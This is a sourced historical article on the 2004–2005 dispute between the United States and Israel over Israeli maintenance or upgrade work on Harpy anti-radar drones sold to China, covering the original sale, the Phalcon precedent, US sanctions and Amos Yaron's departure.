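# The 2004–2005 US–Israel dispute over China's Harpy drones

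## The Harpy, its sale to China and the promises Israel had made by 2004

In 2004 and 2005, the United States and Israel quarrelled over Israeli work on Harpy attack drones that Israel had sold to China years earlier. Israel called the work maintenance, while the Pentagon believed it was an upgrade that Israel had hidden. The dispute ended largely on American terms. In August 2005 the two countries' defence chiefs signed a classified memorandum on sensitive exports, according to The Forward's *Israel Miffed Over Lingering China Flap*. *Between Beijing and Washington* (Yoram Evron, 2013) reports that Israel broke off its defence relations with China and rebuilt its export controls.

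### How the weapon works

The Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that waits in the air for a target and destroys itself in the attack. The state-owned company Israel Aircraft Industries (IAI) built it to attack radars. A crew launches it from a container on a vehicle well behind the front, and nobody has to guide it after that. According to Flight International, the drone flies to an area the crew chose beforehand, circles until its sensor detects an electromagnetic emission, then dives on the source and sets off a 32 kg warhead. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a sales brochure for the current model, advertises a vertical angle of strike, which makes the warhead more destructive. Several Harpys can search one area at the same time without getting in each other's way, according to Military Periscope, a reference service on weapons.

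Published figures for the Harpy's performance vary. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2004 Report to Congress* and Yitzhak Shichor's *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China* (2005) both put its range at about 500 km. The news agency UPI gave 550 km and seven hours in the air in *Israel's China-U.S. weapons dilemma* (2004). Bill Gertz reported a range of 210 miles (about 340 km), two hours over the target and a 48-pound (22 kg) warhead in *China deploys drones from Israel* (Washington Times, 2002). Even the shortest of these ranges is enough for a Harpy to reach Taiwan from the Chinese coast, since the strait is about 160 km wide, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group.

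Air defences depend on radar to find aircraft and to aim missiles at them. A radar crew that keeps transmitting with a Harpy overhead will draw the drone, but switching off leaves them unable to see what else is coming. Either outcome helps an attacker with bombers and missiles waiting. This is why newer sensors that could reportedly find a radar even after its crew had shut it down later caused alarm. Richard Fisher, a specialist on the Chinese military, told Gertz that the drone's only purpose in the strait was "to take out Taiwan's electric eyes and ears". In March 2004 the Pentagon notified Congress of a probable sale to Taiwan of two long-range early-warning radars, worth up to $1.8 billion in total, to give the island more notice of Chinese missile launches.

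The Harpy also concerned the United States because American forces might be sent to the Taiwan area in a crisis. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan after recognising the government in Beijing in 1979, but the Taiwan Relations Act, passed the same year, provides for arms sales to the island and treats any attempt to settle its future by force as a matter of grave concern. When China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan's main ports during the crisis of 1995–96, President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups towards the island. Ships and aircraft on such a mission rely on radar, which the Harpy attacks. The Commission judged that China's Harpys posed a significant threat to US forces in the region and to command and surveillance sites on Taiwan. The US Department of Defense's *Military Power of the People's Republic of China* (2006) later mentioned the Harpy when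 discussing how China might keep opposing forces from getting close enough to fight.

### The original sale

Israel had been selling arms to China since about 1980, more than a decade before the two states had diplomatic relations. Evron counts over sixty deals by 2000, worth $1–2 billion by conservative estimates. Israel kept selling after June 1989, when the United States and its allies cut off military technology to China in response to the killings around Tiananmen Square. P. R. Kumaraswamy, a scholar at Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi, writes that this made Israel China's back door to Western technology. The Harpy was a small part of this trade. Shichor, a professor at the University of Haifa, reports a price of $55–70 million for about one hundred drones.

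Other accounts differ from his. Flight International dated the purchase to 1994 and said the number was undisclosed. Shichor writes that the two sides negotiated in the mid-1990s and completed the sale of the hundred drones by 1999, while Evron places the sale in the late 1990s. *China's Military UAV Industry*, a 2013 paper by the Commission's staff, says only "the 1990s". But the Department of Defense wrote that Israel transferred the drones in 2001, a date it had already used in its 2005 report on China.

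A contract signed in 1994 and filled over several years would fit most of these dates, but it would fit 2001 only if some drones arrived later than Shichor believed. The date matters because Israel made promises to Washington in 2000 about arms for China, and a delivery in 2001, unlike one in 1999, would have come after them. The Department of Defense gave the year as 2001 without saying how many drones arrived or how it knew.

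The number of Harpys sold is also uncertain. A source whom UPI called well placed said that Israel had sold China "a few tens". Shichor repeats a reported figure of one hundred, which works out at $550,000–700,000 per drone, but does not claim to have confirmed it. Gertz, citing defence analysts, wrote that South Korea bought one hundred Harpys in 1997, so someone may have confused the two customers, though there is no proof. Flight International reported that China had signed a $100 million deal for "a large number" of the latest model, with a datalink to an operator. Neither the price nor the equipment matches the other accounts of the original sale. The report could be a garbled account of the later upgrade or a record of another order, and it is weak evidence for revising the other accounts.

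Shichor writes that Israel reported the deal to the US government, which was upset but did not explicitly object. Alex Fishman, defence specialist of the Israeli newspaper Yediot Aharonot, gave the same account in December 2004. UPI quoted him as saying that the Americans "did not express determined objections" and that people in Israel took this to mean that everything was permitted. According to FlightGlobal, some officials claimed that the drones had gone to China with American consent, which is a stronger claim than Shichor or Fishman makes.

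Douglas Feith, then the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, however, reportedly told associates that the Pentagon did not know Israel had sold China such a system and that Israel had neither reported the sale nor obtained approval. The remark is second-hand, and it can only refer to the time of the sale, since the Pentagon's July 2003 report on Chinese military power listed the Harpys. The contract was made during the Clinton administration. Feith joined the department under the next president, in 2001, and what Israel told Clinton's officials may not have reached their successors. It is more likely that Israel did notify the United States, but the evidence comes from newspaper and scholarly accounts with no published document behind them.

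Israel also argued that it could make the sale without US approval, because the Harpy contained no American subsystems and Israel's standing commitment to seek approval applied to systems with American components or know-how. But by the time the Harpys became a public issue, Israel had lost the same argument over a much bigger deal.

### The Phalcon affair

The Phalcon was an airborne early-warning radar made by an IAI subsidiary. Israel planned to mount it on Russian-built aircraft for China. Such aircraft can monitor a wide area of airspace and direct a battle from behind the front. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu signed the contract in July 1996. China was to buy four of the aircraft, perhaps eight, and Israel's estimated earnings were $1 billion.

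According to Israeli accounts that Kumaraswamy cites, Washington had known of the deal since 1996 at the latest and kept quiet until 25 October 1999, when the first aircraft landed in Israel for fitting. American officials then objected that the radar would shift the balance in the Taiwan Strait towards China and could raise US casualties in a war there. Israel replied that it had informed Washington in advance and that the system included no protected US technology, a claim that, Evron notes, Washington never challenged. Sonny Callahan, chairman of the House subcommittee that handled foreign aid, nevertheless announced that he would block $250 million of Israel's annual aid. Prime Minister Ehud Barak stopped the sale on 12 July 2000, during the Camp David talks with the Palestinians and hours before Congress was to vote on the money.

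Barak stopped short of cancelling the radar deal, and a spokesperson said that Israel would keep looking for ways to carry it out if circumstances changed. The new Bush administration refused to reopen the matter, and in July 2001 Barak's successor, Ariel Sharon, wrote to the Chinese president to end the deal, as the Arms Control Association reported in *Israel Cancels Radar Deal With China*. In March 2002 Israel agreed to pay China $350 million in compensation, $160 million more than the advance it had received, though Kumaraswamy also records a suggestion that the sum was only $75 million. Israel's defence ministry now had reason to know that American silence did not necessarily mean consent, and that the United States might object even to an all-Israeli product.

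It is less clear what Israel promised in order to repair relations with Washington. Evron describes new arrangements for the Israeli defence ministry to consult with the Pentagon and State Department on defence exports to China, but no thorough change to Israel's own export controls. Shichor refers to understandings reached in 2000 under which Israel should have reported a new deal and obtained US approval for it. Amos Yaron, then the defence ministry's director general and top civil servant, told a parliamentary committee that the commitment was "not to harm any American interests", UPI reported.

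A duty to seek approval lets Washington decide, whereas a promise to do no harm leaves Israel to judge what counts as harm. Neither Shichor nor UPI quotes a text showing which obligation Israel had accepted or whether it covered contracts from the 1990s, a question that became part of the dispute.

### The suspension of January 2003

The Harpy sale became public in July 2002. Citing unnamed defence officials, Gertz reported that US intelligence had seen Chinese forces moving several of the drones close to the coast during large exercises in Fujian province, opposite Taiwan. An IAI spokesman would not say whether the company had sold the drones.

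According to the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, the Bush administration asked Israel in December 2002 to end all arms trade with China. Haaretz reported on 2 January 2003 that Israel had frozen all defence contacts with China, and quoted an Israeli defence source who called the request a "dictate" that left the government no choice. Voice of America reported in *US Pushes Israel to Halt Defense Sales to China* (2003) that the State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, acknowledged continuing talks with Israel about such sales but did not confirm the freeze. Unnamed Israeli officials complained that the Americans wanted the Chinese arms market for themselves. Boucher rejected this that day and again at the State Department's *Daily Press Briefing* (2003) on 3 January, saying the issue was strategic, not commercial. China declared that no country had the right to interfere in its military trade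 with Israel.

In public, Israel described something much softer than a freeze. Asked whether sales had stopped, a defence ministry spokesperson said that relations with China required "consideration of specific issues" from time to time, with American sensitivity in mind. An anonymous official told the Arms Control Association for *Israeli Arms Exports to China of Growing Concern to U.S* (2003) that Israel was committed to refraining from exports that would harm US security, but would probably go on selling China some military equipment that was readily available on the world market. An anonymous Washington expert had the impression that the United States wanted to cut the trade as far as possible, while Israel wanted to restrain it as little as possible.

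There were two versions of the January 2003 promise from the start, one a suspension of all contacts on arms exports and the other a narrower assurance about harmful items. Events over the next year fit the narrower one better. The two governments set up a framework for discussing Israeli defence assistance to China. Yaron said in December 2003 that within this framework there were things Israel could do "and are doing" and others that were more problematic. That same month Defense News, a trade newspaper, reported that the ministry had granted more than a dozen licences to market specific products and services in China. Israeli firms proposed to sell the Chinese military a rifle, surveillance gear and a range of unmanned aircraft, among other systems. In March 2004 Yaron was in Beijing for talks on restoring defence ties. If Israel had stopped all contacts in January 2003, it had resumed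 them well before the quarrel over the Harpys broke out.

### The Commission's report of June 2004

In June 2004 the Commission, which Congress had created in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affected US security, repeated its 2002 finding that Israel was second only to Russia as a supplier of weapons systems to China. It noted the January 2003 assurance and the talks that followed. It added that the Chinese military had apparently put the Harpy into service, since the drones had appeared in the 2002 exercises.

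In *Sources: Arms to China claims - recycled media reports*, an article in the business newspaper Globes, sources at the Israeli embassy in Washington dismissed the charges. They said that the complaints came mostly from old Israeli press stories, that Israel had never passed US technology to China and that it needed no licence to export its own technology. They also pointed out that Israel had suspended its negotiations with China in January 2003, as the Commission acknowledged.

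The endnotes partly support this. The passage on Israel has eight, and nearly all cite newspapers, newsletters and magazines, though a fair share of these were American. Only one cites a US government document, but it is the note for the Harpy sale, which makes the sale the best-supported claim in the passage. The embassy had a stronger case on US technology. The Commission wrote that it remained concerned about Israeli transfers of American-origin technology but gave no example in that passage. The Harpy was not an example, because it had no American subsystems.

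The recommendations could have harmed Israel more than the criticism. The Commission asked Congress to restrict foreign contractors that sold China sensitive military technology or weapons systems from taking part in cooperative US defence research, development and production. It suggested that the restriction could be limited to the fields of technology involved in the sale. It also wanted an annual Pentagon report on foreign arms sales to China, "particularly from Russia and Israel". Roger Robinson, the Commission's chairman, presented the proposals to the House Armed Services Committee on 16 June and noted that the committee had already included a similar restriction on contractors in its defence authorisation bill (*Statement of Roger W. Robinson, Jr*, 2004).

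This was a serious threat to a company like IAI, which had American partners and a Chinese customer. Yet the Commission's vice chairman, Richard D'Amato, told Reuters that the restriction should not apply to Israel and that the United States should negotiate with Israel separately. But he added that, despite what he called strenuous American efforts, there was still not the level of cooperation and assurance "that has relieved our concerns".

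## Was the work on China's drones maintenance or an upgrade?

In March 2004, three months before the Commission published its report, the Pentagon asked Amos Yaron whether Israel had sold China any more Harpys. By December the two defence establishments were arguing over Harpy components that China had sent back to Israel. Israel called the work maintenance, which restores a weapon to the performance it had when sold, while the Pentagon called it an upgrade, which gives a weapon new abilities.

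### The two cases

The Harpy drones China had bought could attack a radar only while it was transmitting. Israel had since developed better sensors, and the Pentagon believed it was about to supply them to the Chinese military, which had already practised with the Harpy opposite Taiwan. The Pentagon considered this a new deal that Israel had to report and get approved, regardless of what Washington had tolerated in the 1990s. According to Evron, Washington also accused senior Israeli defence officials of hiding an upgrade by saying that the drones were in for maintenance. "We're fed up with your bluffs," an unnamed senior Pentagon official told the newspaper Yediot Aharonot, UPI reported.

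Israel replied that arms companies normally maintain the weapons they sell. Shichor points out that arms sales usually include overhaul, spare parts and training, so Washington could hardly object to these after grudgingly accepting the original deal. An Israeli official told UPI that there was "nothing American" in the drones. China owned them, and the contract predated any promise Israel had made about arms for China.

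On 29 December 2004, Yaron told the Knesset's Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee that there was "definitely a crisis" with the Pentagon, but that the talks concerned replacement parts for the drones "and no more than that", Globes (2004) reported. He called the American suspicions baseless and said that Israel had broken no US law or obligation to the United States.

Yaron refused to give the full committee any details to support this, saying that the press would get hold of them and that "foreign intelligence services collect newspaper items". Earlier that day he had spent an hour and a half with its secret subcommittee on intelligence, and UPI reported that he seemed to have convinced those members. Four members of the full committee walked out, and Yossi Sarid, a former minister, reportedly told Yaron, "I cannot trust you." Uri Ariel, one of the four, told UPI that he did not know whether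 Israel was upgrading the drones or merely repairing them.

### What happened to the drones and parts

UPI, citing Yediot Aharonot, reported Yaron as saying that Israel supplied China with spare parts in 2002. Sources disagree about a further arrangement the two sides made in 2003. Shichor writes that Israel agreed to a Chinese request to renew its "spare-part inventory" and informed Washington. US sources told Flight International that China signed a contract with IAI that year to upgrade its drones.

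In 2004 China asked for seven more kits. Yaron ordered his staff not to deliver them because of American sensitivity, according to the same Yediot Aharonot account, which does not explain what a kit contained. Shichor believes that Harpy components from China probably reached Israel in August 2004. The quarrel became public on 15 December, when Israel's Channel 2 reported on an unnamed weapons system that China had sent back.

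Goods were therefore moving in both directions, and press accounts often confused the two. Israel could simply not ship the seven kits, but the components that arrived from China were a harder problem because they belonged to China and Washington wanted Israel to keep them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Seek to Cut Deal On China Arms Sales* describes the dispute as being over a planned sale of spare parts for as many as one hundred Harpys. The Forward's *China Crisis Straining U.S.-Israel Ties* describes whole aircraft going back to Israel. UPI's source mentioned only "several components", and Shichor writes that China kept most if not all of its drones, which suggests that China sent parts rather than whole aircraft.

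Two of the dates given by The Washington Times (2005) cannot be right. The newspaper reported in August 2005 that China had asked for the upgrade that April and that the request had triggered the American restrictions, but by April the dispute had already been in the newspapers for four months. The paper may have confused the request with the Pentagon's decision to stop sharing some information on the F-35 fighter, which The Forward places in April 2005. The Washington Times article also says that officials first spotted China's Harpys in 2003, although the newspaper had reported the sighting in July 2002.

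Evron dates Israel's agreement to do the work to 2005, which is also too late. Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System* dates part of the work itself to 2005. That is possible, since components were still in Israel and O'Sullivan's *Mofaz postpones DC trip, delays deal over China defense sales* reported in July that the Americans believed an upgrade was under way.

### What the work was

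According to Defense Update, the existing Harpy compares each radar signal it receives with a stored library of hostile radars and ranks the threats by priority. If a radar's crew switches it off in time, the drone can break off its attack and resume circling. If the drone finds no target, it destroys itself at the end of the mission. A crew can therefore save its radar by keeping it off until the drone's mission ends.

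American officials feared that Israel would enable China's Harpies to find radars even after their crews had switched them off to avoid attack. Shichor writes that the upgrade may have included sensors for this purpose. A silent radar gives the Harpy's receiver no signal to detect, so the drone would need another way to locate it, most likely a camera. Flight International described an improved Harpy with a dual sensor, one part electromagnetic and the other electro-optical, which forms an image. The radar signal could draw the drone to the right area, and the camera could then pick out the target after the signal stopped. Defense Update describes a related proposal to foreign customers, in which a combination of "seeker and killer drones" would identify silent radars by sight and attack them.

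Flight International also said that the improved model would have a datalink, a radio connection through which ground forces could assign drones to targets. IAI's idea was to send a squadron to circle over an area while a ground station or a manned aircraft told it about possible targets and set the order of attack. A datalink would let a commander change the plan as the battle developed, whereas the older Harpy follows the instructions its crew gave it before launch.

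Nobody has shown that China ordered any of this equipment. Flight International described IAI's improved model, not the terms of the Chinese contract, and the Arms Control Association reported the new sensors as something US officials feared. Apart from the doubtful report of a $100 million order for Harpys with a datalink, the connection to China is inferred. But IAI did have the technology. According to Shichor, the company developed it after selling the Harpy to China and put it into a new model that it reportedly sold to Taiwan.

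An invented example shows how much the word "maintenance" could cover. Suppose a Harpy comes back to the factory with a worn fuel pump, and a technician replaces it with a new one of the same model. Both governments would call that maintenance. The radar receiver has also failed, but the factory no longer makes that model. The technician fits the current one, which covers a wider range of frequencies. Israel could call this maintenance because the drone needs a receiver and the old type is unavailable. The Pentagon could call it an upgrade because the drone can now find radars it would have missed before. Then the technician adds a camera. The drone never had one, so this is plainly an upgrade, and Israel could defend it only by arguing that the contract allowed it.

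The public descriptions of the parts are too vague to show whether supplying them was maintenance or an upgrade. In Globes' *It's nothing like the Phalcon deal*, an Israeli defence analyst said that the dispute involved "only a few small, unimportant spare parts" and that supplying them was not an upgrade. The article also reports the Pentagon's view that the parts would improve the drones significantly and give them new capabilities. A small part can do that, so the two descriptions could both be true.

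The evidence is better on what Israel had agreed to do. An Israeli defence official told UPI that the agreement with China provided for both maintenance and upgrading, and that Israel was following it. Globes' *Harpy UAV compromise with US* (2005) reports that the defence minister, Shaul Mofaz, said on a visit to Washington in March 2005 that "we'll know what the fate of the upgrade will be" once the affair was over. China seems to have expected an upgrade too. Shichor cites unofficial Chinese sources who threatened sanctions against Israeli companies if Israel did not upgrade the drones as earlier agreements required.

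The two Israeli statements carry particular weight because they undercut what the defence ministry was telling the public. Journalists' wording is much weaker evidence. Ze'ev Schiff, the defence commentator of Haaretz, wrote in December 2004 that China had sent the drones back "for an upgrade", according to a US embassy press summary in Scoop's *Israel Media Reaction*. By July 2005 the same newspaper was writing about a sale of replacement parts, according to a later summary in Scoop's *Israel Media Reaction* (2005). The reported price is also weak evidence. HeraldNet's *China angry at U.S. in weapons deal* (2004) put the deal at tens of millions of dollars, which would be a lot for routine servicing of drones that had cost $55–70 million new. But the article mentions both the original sale and the upgrade just before giving the figure, so the figure could refer to either.

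The best evidence for Israel's claim that the work was maintenance comes from the Pentagon. In July 2005, the Office of the Secretary of Defense sent Congress its annual report, *The Military Power of the People's Republic of China* (2005). In it, the department dated the transfer of the Harpys to 2001 and wrote that the Israelis had "conducted maintenance on HARPY parts during 2003-2004". It mentioned neither an upgrade nor any concealment. This was a concession, because the department used Israel's term for the work carried out by the end of 2004, seven months into a public quarrel over that term.

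The department's sentence about maintenance did not concede anything about work that Israel had planned. It appears in a passage on what China had obtained from foreign suppliers, where an upgrade that Israel never delivered would not belong. The department did not drop its complaint either. In August, The Washington Times repeated the sentence but still gave Israel's plan to upgrade the drones as the reason for the American restrictions. Officials may also have preferred a mild word because a settlement was under negotiation, but there is no evidence that this was their reason.

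The evidence is easiest to explain if Israel had agreed to an upgrade but had finished only maintenance by the end of 2004. That would explain why the Pentagon wrote of maintenance in the past tense while Mofaz spoke of an upgrade that was still undecided. It would also make Yaron's statement to the Knesset misleading, because the talks with Washington would have concerned more than replacement parts. If Israel planned nothing beyond repairs, Mofaz's remark and the official's description of the contract are hard to explain. It remains unknown how much of the upgrade, if any, Israel had carried out.

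### What Israel told Washington, and when

According to Shichor, Israel reported the 2003 agreement to Washington as a deal for spare parts. This is consistent with Channel 2's report, as relayed in Dawn's *Israel-China arms deal worries US* (2004), that Washington had allowed Israel to take the system back for repair but had not authorised an upgrade. If so, American officials knew that the components were coming and objected when they learned, or came to believe, that Israel meant to do more than repair them. Shichor writes that they believed this by December 2004 but does not say what persuaded them.

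Defence sources in Washington gave Globes another version on 16 December. They said that Israel had sold China maintenance parts without notifying the United States, assuming that American approval of the original system covered them. They also said that the system was not in itself a weapon, which is untrue of the Harpy, so they either knew little about the case or were disguising it. Their version and Shichor's could both be true if Israel did not tell the United States about the parts it supplied in 2002 but did report the 2003 agreement.

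According to UPI, the Pentagon asked whether Israel had sold China more drones, and Yaron replied in March 2004 that it had provided spare parts in 2002. UPI does not record him mentioning the 2003 agreement. An answer that omitted it could have been accurate, since the question was about drones, but would still have left the Pentagon feeling deceived when the components turned up in Israel. However, UPI got its account from an Israeli newspaper, and its summary may leave out something Yaron said.

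The American accusations varied in strength. According to The Forward, officials accused Israel of failing to provide timely and complete information. PINR's *Return of the Red Card* (2005) refers to "incomplete disclosure". Globes reported in January 2005 that Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's policy chief, believed Yaron had withheld details of the deal, although Israel had explicitly committed to disclose its military relations with China in full. By June, Flight Daily News reported a belief in Washington that Israeli officials had "lied to them".

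The charge of incomplete disclosure is easier to accept than the charge of lying. Even Ephraim Sneh, a former deputy defence minister who had backed Yaron in December, told The Forward that there had been "a series of mistakes", though he insisted that "our officials did not cheat". Proving a lie would require evidence that Yaron or his colleagues knew of a planned upgrade when they described the work as maintenance, and the Pentagon has published none. But Israeli officials also made public statements that were hard to reconcile with the facts. As the dispute broke, some told Israel Radio that Israel had sold China no weapons since the Phalcon affair, according to the embassy's summary for 16 December in Scoop's *Israel Media Reaction*. That could be true only if spare parts for a weapon did not count and the Pentagon was wrong to date the transfer of the Harpys to 2001.

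### Whether the promises covered an older contract

Israel regarded the upgrade as part of the original deal, which it had made before the understandings of 2000 and the assurance of January 2003. Shichor writes that the Pentagon saw it as a separate transaction that it had never authorised and that Israel should have submitted for approval. The answer depends partly on whether IAI and China signed a new upgrade contract in 2003. If they did, as Flight International's sources said, Israel's argument fails, because the contract came after the understandings of 2000 and perhaps after the January assurance. Israel's argument is stronger if China was only requesting services promised in the old contract. The Israeli official who told UPI about "that old agreement" supports this second reading, but he had an obvious interest in promoting it.

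Even an old contract gave Israel only limited protection. According to Yaron, Israel had promised not to harm American interests, and a new sensor would do the same harm regardless of when the contract was signed. Israel had told the Arms Control Association in January 2003 that it might continue selling China equipment readily available on the world market. A seeker for attacking silent radars would hardly qualify. Israel had also learned from the Phalcon affair that the United States did not accept an existing contract as a reason to let a delivery go ahead.

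Yaron seems to have understood that the old contract did not settle the matter, since he held back the seven kits. He may have done so as a courtesy, not because he thought Israel was obliged to, but he still did not act as though the contract ruled out American objections.

The Pentagon's argument would be weaker if the work was only maintenance. Repairing a Harpy preserves a threat to American ships and Taiwanese radars, so a strict reading of "no harm" could forbid even a new fuel pump. But if Channel 2 was right, Washington had allowed the repairs, so it cannot have thought at the time that Israel's promises ruled them out.

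### Whether the work used American technology

Israel had committed to seek American approval for systems with US components or know-how, but this commitment did not cover the original Harpy, which had no American subsystems. Haaretz reported that this was why Israelis were astonished when the United States demanded that Israel keep the drones.

The American reply concerned the new work, not the original drone. Flight Daily News reported the US claim that Israel had upgraded the drones with new technology that the United States had shared with it. In the Mail & Guardian's *Israel scraps arms deal with China* (2005), American defence officials said that Israel had used technology they did not want China to have. The Forward reported that Washington thought the upgrade might violate understandings that barred Israel from passing on American military technology without the Pentagon's permission.

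If this was true, Yaron was wrong to say that Israel had met all its obligations, and the age of the contract would not have changed that.
Showing that every part came from an Israeli factory would not have been enough either, because the commitment covered know-how as well as components. An Israeli engineer could have built a sensor entirely from local parts while using methods learned in a joint project.

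The claim about shared technology is the least supported of the American charges. The accounts from December 2004 and January 2005 concern new capabilities and a lack of disclosure. The shared-technology claim first appears in the press in May 2005, when Shichor wrote that the Pentagon "must have been concerned" about leaks from joint work on an even more advanced model. This was his inference about a risk to future technology, not a finding about the parts in Israel. None of the later reports names the component, the joint programme it came from or the official making the accusation.

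## How Washington applied pressure and what Israel gave up

The Pentagon's first step was to stop dealing with Amos Yaron, who had previously had access to its most senior officials. *MemCon DSD* (Caldwell, 2002), a declassified cover note, refers to Yaron's conversation with Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary of defence, and lists Douglas Feith as receiving a copy. UPI, citing Yediot Aharonot, reported that by December 2004 Wolfowitz and Feith were boycotting Yaron, though the newspaper described both men as his personal friends.

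General John Jumper, the US Air Force chief of staff, called off a visit to Israel that month. Israeli sources told Haaretz that the Pentagon had instructed him not to meet Yaron, according to UPI (2004). A Pentagon delegation also cancelled a December visit. Globes reported that the delegation had refused to meet Yaron, and that the Israeli ministry, with Defence Minister Shaul Mofaz's full backing, had rejected that condition.

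Channel 2 reported on 15 December that the Pentagon also wanted Yaron dismissed, and leading Israeli media named Feith as the official behind the demand. According to Haaretz, when Herzl Bodinger, a former Israeli air force commander, tried to mediate, Feith replied, "It's either me or Yaron." The Pentagon promptly denied seeking the dismissal. Two of its spokespeople read Globes an identical statement that said in part, "we don't tell other countries who their officials will be". Israel's ambassador in Washington, Daniel Ayalon, said the Pentagon had called the Haaretz report "utter nonsense". Yaron also denied that American officials had demanded his dismissal. None of these denials addressed the refusal to meet him, and The Forward's *Newsdesk August 19, 2005* (2005) reported that he was still on an American blacklist eight months later.

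Prime Minister Ariel Sharon told a Knesset committee that Yaron was "an honest, reliable man and an excellent director general", and Mofaz said he had no intention of replacing him. But Yossi Sarid argued that Wolfowitz and Feith were Israel's most trusted friends in the United States, and that if they did not trust Yaron, nobody could trust the defence establishment. Dawn's *China condemns US pressure over drones* (2004) reports that Sarid called Yaron's assurance that the problem would be solved "a ridiculous answer". Uri Ariel, who also walked out of the committee, was angry at Yaron's silence but thought the Americans were exaggerating. He told UPI that Israel was entitled to upgrade the drones if they contained no American parts and did not endanger the United States.

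In March 2005 Mofaz flew to Washington without Yaron. According to The Forward's *U.S. Suspends Cooperation With Israel on Fighter Jet*, he named Bodinger to represent Israel in the talks on the Harpys and told reporters that the dispute over China was the main reason for his trip. Shichor writes that before leaving, Mofaz warned the heads of some fifty Israeli defence firms that they needed written permission to negotiate with China or even to go there. The Forward reports a similar order after his return that also covered civilian products.

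### The freeze on joint projects

In April the Pentagon stopped sharing some information with Israel about the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter, a US-led multinational programme. A Pentagon spokesman, Major Paul Swiergosz, confirmed this in an email to The Forward. He called Israel a partner in the programme but wrote that there was some technology and information "that we are not comfortable sharing" until the two sides had resolved the security issues. Washington still intended to sell Israel the finished aircraft. Derek Mitchell, who had headed China affairs at the Pentagon under President Clinton, called the step "very symbolic" and warned that the dispute could "get ugly" if Israel persisted.

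On 12 June Haaretz reported a much wider freeze. *US imposes sanctions against Israeli arms industry over sales to China*, an Associated Press story on DefenceTalk, lists the measures. The United States had suspended work with Israel on an advanced imaging system and the Hunter 2 unmanned aircraft, held back parts for the Israeli army's night-vision equipment and shut Israel out of the F-35's development. American officials would not answer calls from the Israeli defence ministry. Before restoring relations, Washington wanted details of 60 recent Israeli deals with China, a review of how Israel supervised its arms exports and a joint understanding on future sales.

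The 60 deals Washington asked about may not all have been recent. Evron counts over sixty deals in the whole trade up to 2000, and one of his sources is a 2005 article by Ze'ev Schiff of Haaretz. If the two figures have the same origin, Washington was asking about the entire trade.

The day after the Haaretz report, Pentagon spokesman Bryan Whitman said the United States had raised its concerns with Israel, but he declined to discuss specifics, according to SpaceDaily's *US Raises Concerns About Israeli Military Sales To China* (2005). The Mail & Guardian's *US acts over Israeli arms sales to China* (2005) reported that an official at the US embassy in Tel Aviv said the information about sanctions had come from the Israeli government. However, a senior Israeli defence official told the Associated Press anonymously that sanctions were in place.

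After the August settlement, Swiergosz said that "full cooperation will be restored once confidence is built up", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Reach China Arms Deal*. The Pentagon has therefore publicly acknowledged limiting F-35 information and reducing cooperation in general. The claims about night-vision parts, the Hunter 2, the imaging system and the unanswered calls come from press reports.

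Sources also disagree about when the freeze began. The Forward dates the F-35 measure to April 2005. The New York Sun's *U.S. and Israel Work to Resolve Conflict Over Arms Sales to China*, however, reported that the Pentagon had barred Israel from the fighter programme, and from research on robotic tanks, in December 2004. The Mail & Guardian wrote on 13 June 2005 that the sanctions had lasted at least three months, and two weeks later that they had lasted six months. The Pentagon may have introduced its measures one by one and announced only the limit on F-35 information.

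The Mail & Guardian's first article also said that Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice had approved the sanctions seven months earlier. FlightGlobal attributes the claim that they approved the sanctions to Haaretz. Seven months earlier was November 2004, when Rice was still national security adviser, and she didn't become secretary of state until late January 2005. She could have approved the sanctions in her previous job, or later than the newspaper said.

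### Israel's retreat

In late May Israel seemed to have reached a compromise. Globes reported that Israel would not upgrade the Harpys and that the United States had withdrawn its demand to confiscate them. An Israeli source told the newspaper that this was "the general direction", and sources in Washington expected cooperation on the F-35 to resume. The report of the wider freeze came less than three weeks later.

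On 19 June, while Rice was visiting Israel, Foreign Minister Silvan Shalom made a qualified apology on Israel Radio. If Israel had done things that the Americans found unacceptable, "then we are sorry", he said, but it had done them "with the utmost innocence", according to the US embassy's press summary in Scoop. A week later Haaretz reported that Sharon and Mofaz had decided not to send the Harpy parts back to China and had agreed to apply the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to the Daily Star's *Israel bows to US over arms exports* (2005). The arrangement is a voluntary regime for controlling exports of conventional arms and dual-use (civilian and military) goods. An Israeli delegation was about to leave for Washington to negotiate a memorandum.

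Schiff wrote in *U.S.-Israel Crisis Deepens Over Defense Exports* that the Americans made harsher demands after Israel "raised a white flag" with these concessions. They wanted the Knesset to pass a law within 18 months to tighten oversight of military exports, and a written apology from Israel and from Mofaz.

Mofaz cancelled a July trip to Washington, where he had expected to complete the memorandum. O'Sullivan reported that Israeli defence officials said he was staying to deal with Palestinian violence and denied that the memorandum's wording was a factor. But on 27 July, according to Ynet's *U.S. pressures Israel over China deal*, defence officials admitted that he had cancelled because of continuing disagreements with the United States. The Forward reported that the new demands, including the apology, had prompted the cancellation, but the Israeli officials it spoke to confirmed only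 that the two sides had failed to agree on tighter export controls.

Washington seems to have settled without the written apology. The Forward wrote in its 19 August issue, just after the two governments announced their understanding, that Israel had not apologised. Earlier that month the paper had called Shalom's radio remarks a public apology, so it probably meant that Israel had not given the written one.

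### Yaron's departure

Before Yaron lost his post, Israel removed him and Yehiel Horev, the ministry's security chief, from the arms-export talks with Washington because Pentagon officials had called them unreliable, according to JTA, a Jewish news agency. *Crisis with U.S. over arms sales* (Benhorin, 2005) reported that Washington wanted both men dismissed, along with the heads of the ministry's purchasing office in New York and its arms-export department. According to the report, the demand was not part of the official American terms, but the United States would refuse to take part in joint ventures while the four remained. The Israeli ministry denied the report.

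Sources differ on whether Yaron, the director general, was forced out. Kumaraswamy's *At What Cost Israel-China Ties?* (2006) says he resigned in August 2005 over the controversy. JTA also calls it a resignation and reports that he told Mofaz he would step down the following month, after six years in the job, so he probably gave notice in August and left in September. Benn (2005), reporting for Haaretz on remarks Yaron made on 31 August, called it a retirement. But The Jerusalem Post's *Arms sales to China resume* describes his dismissal as an "unwritten" condition of the August settlement, and Evron writes that Washington demanded the removal of the officials involved, above all the director general.

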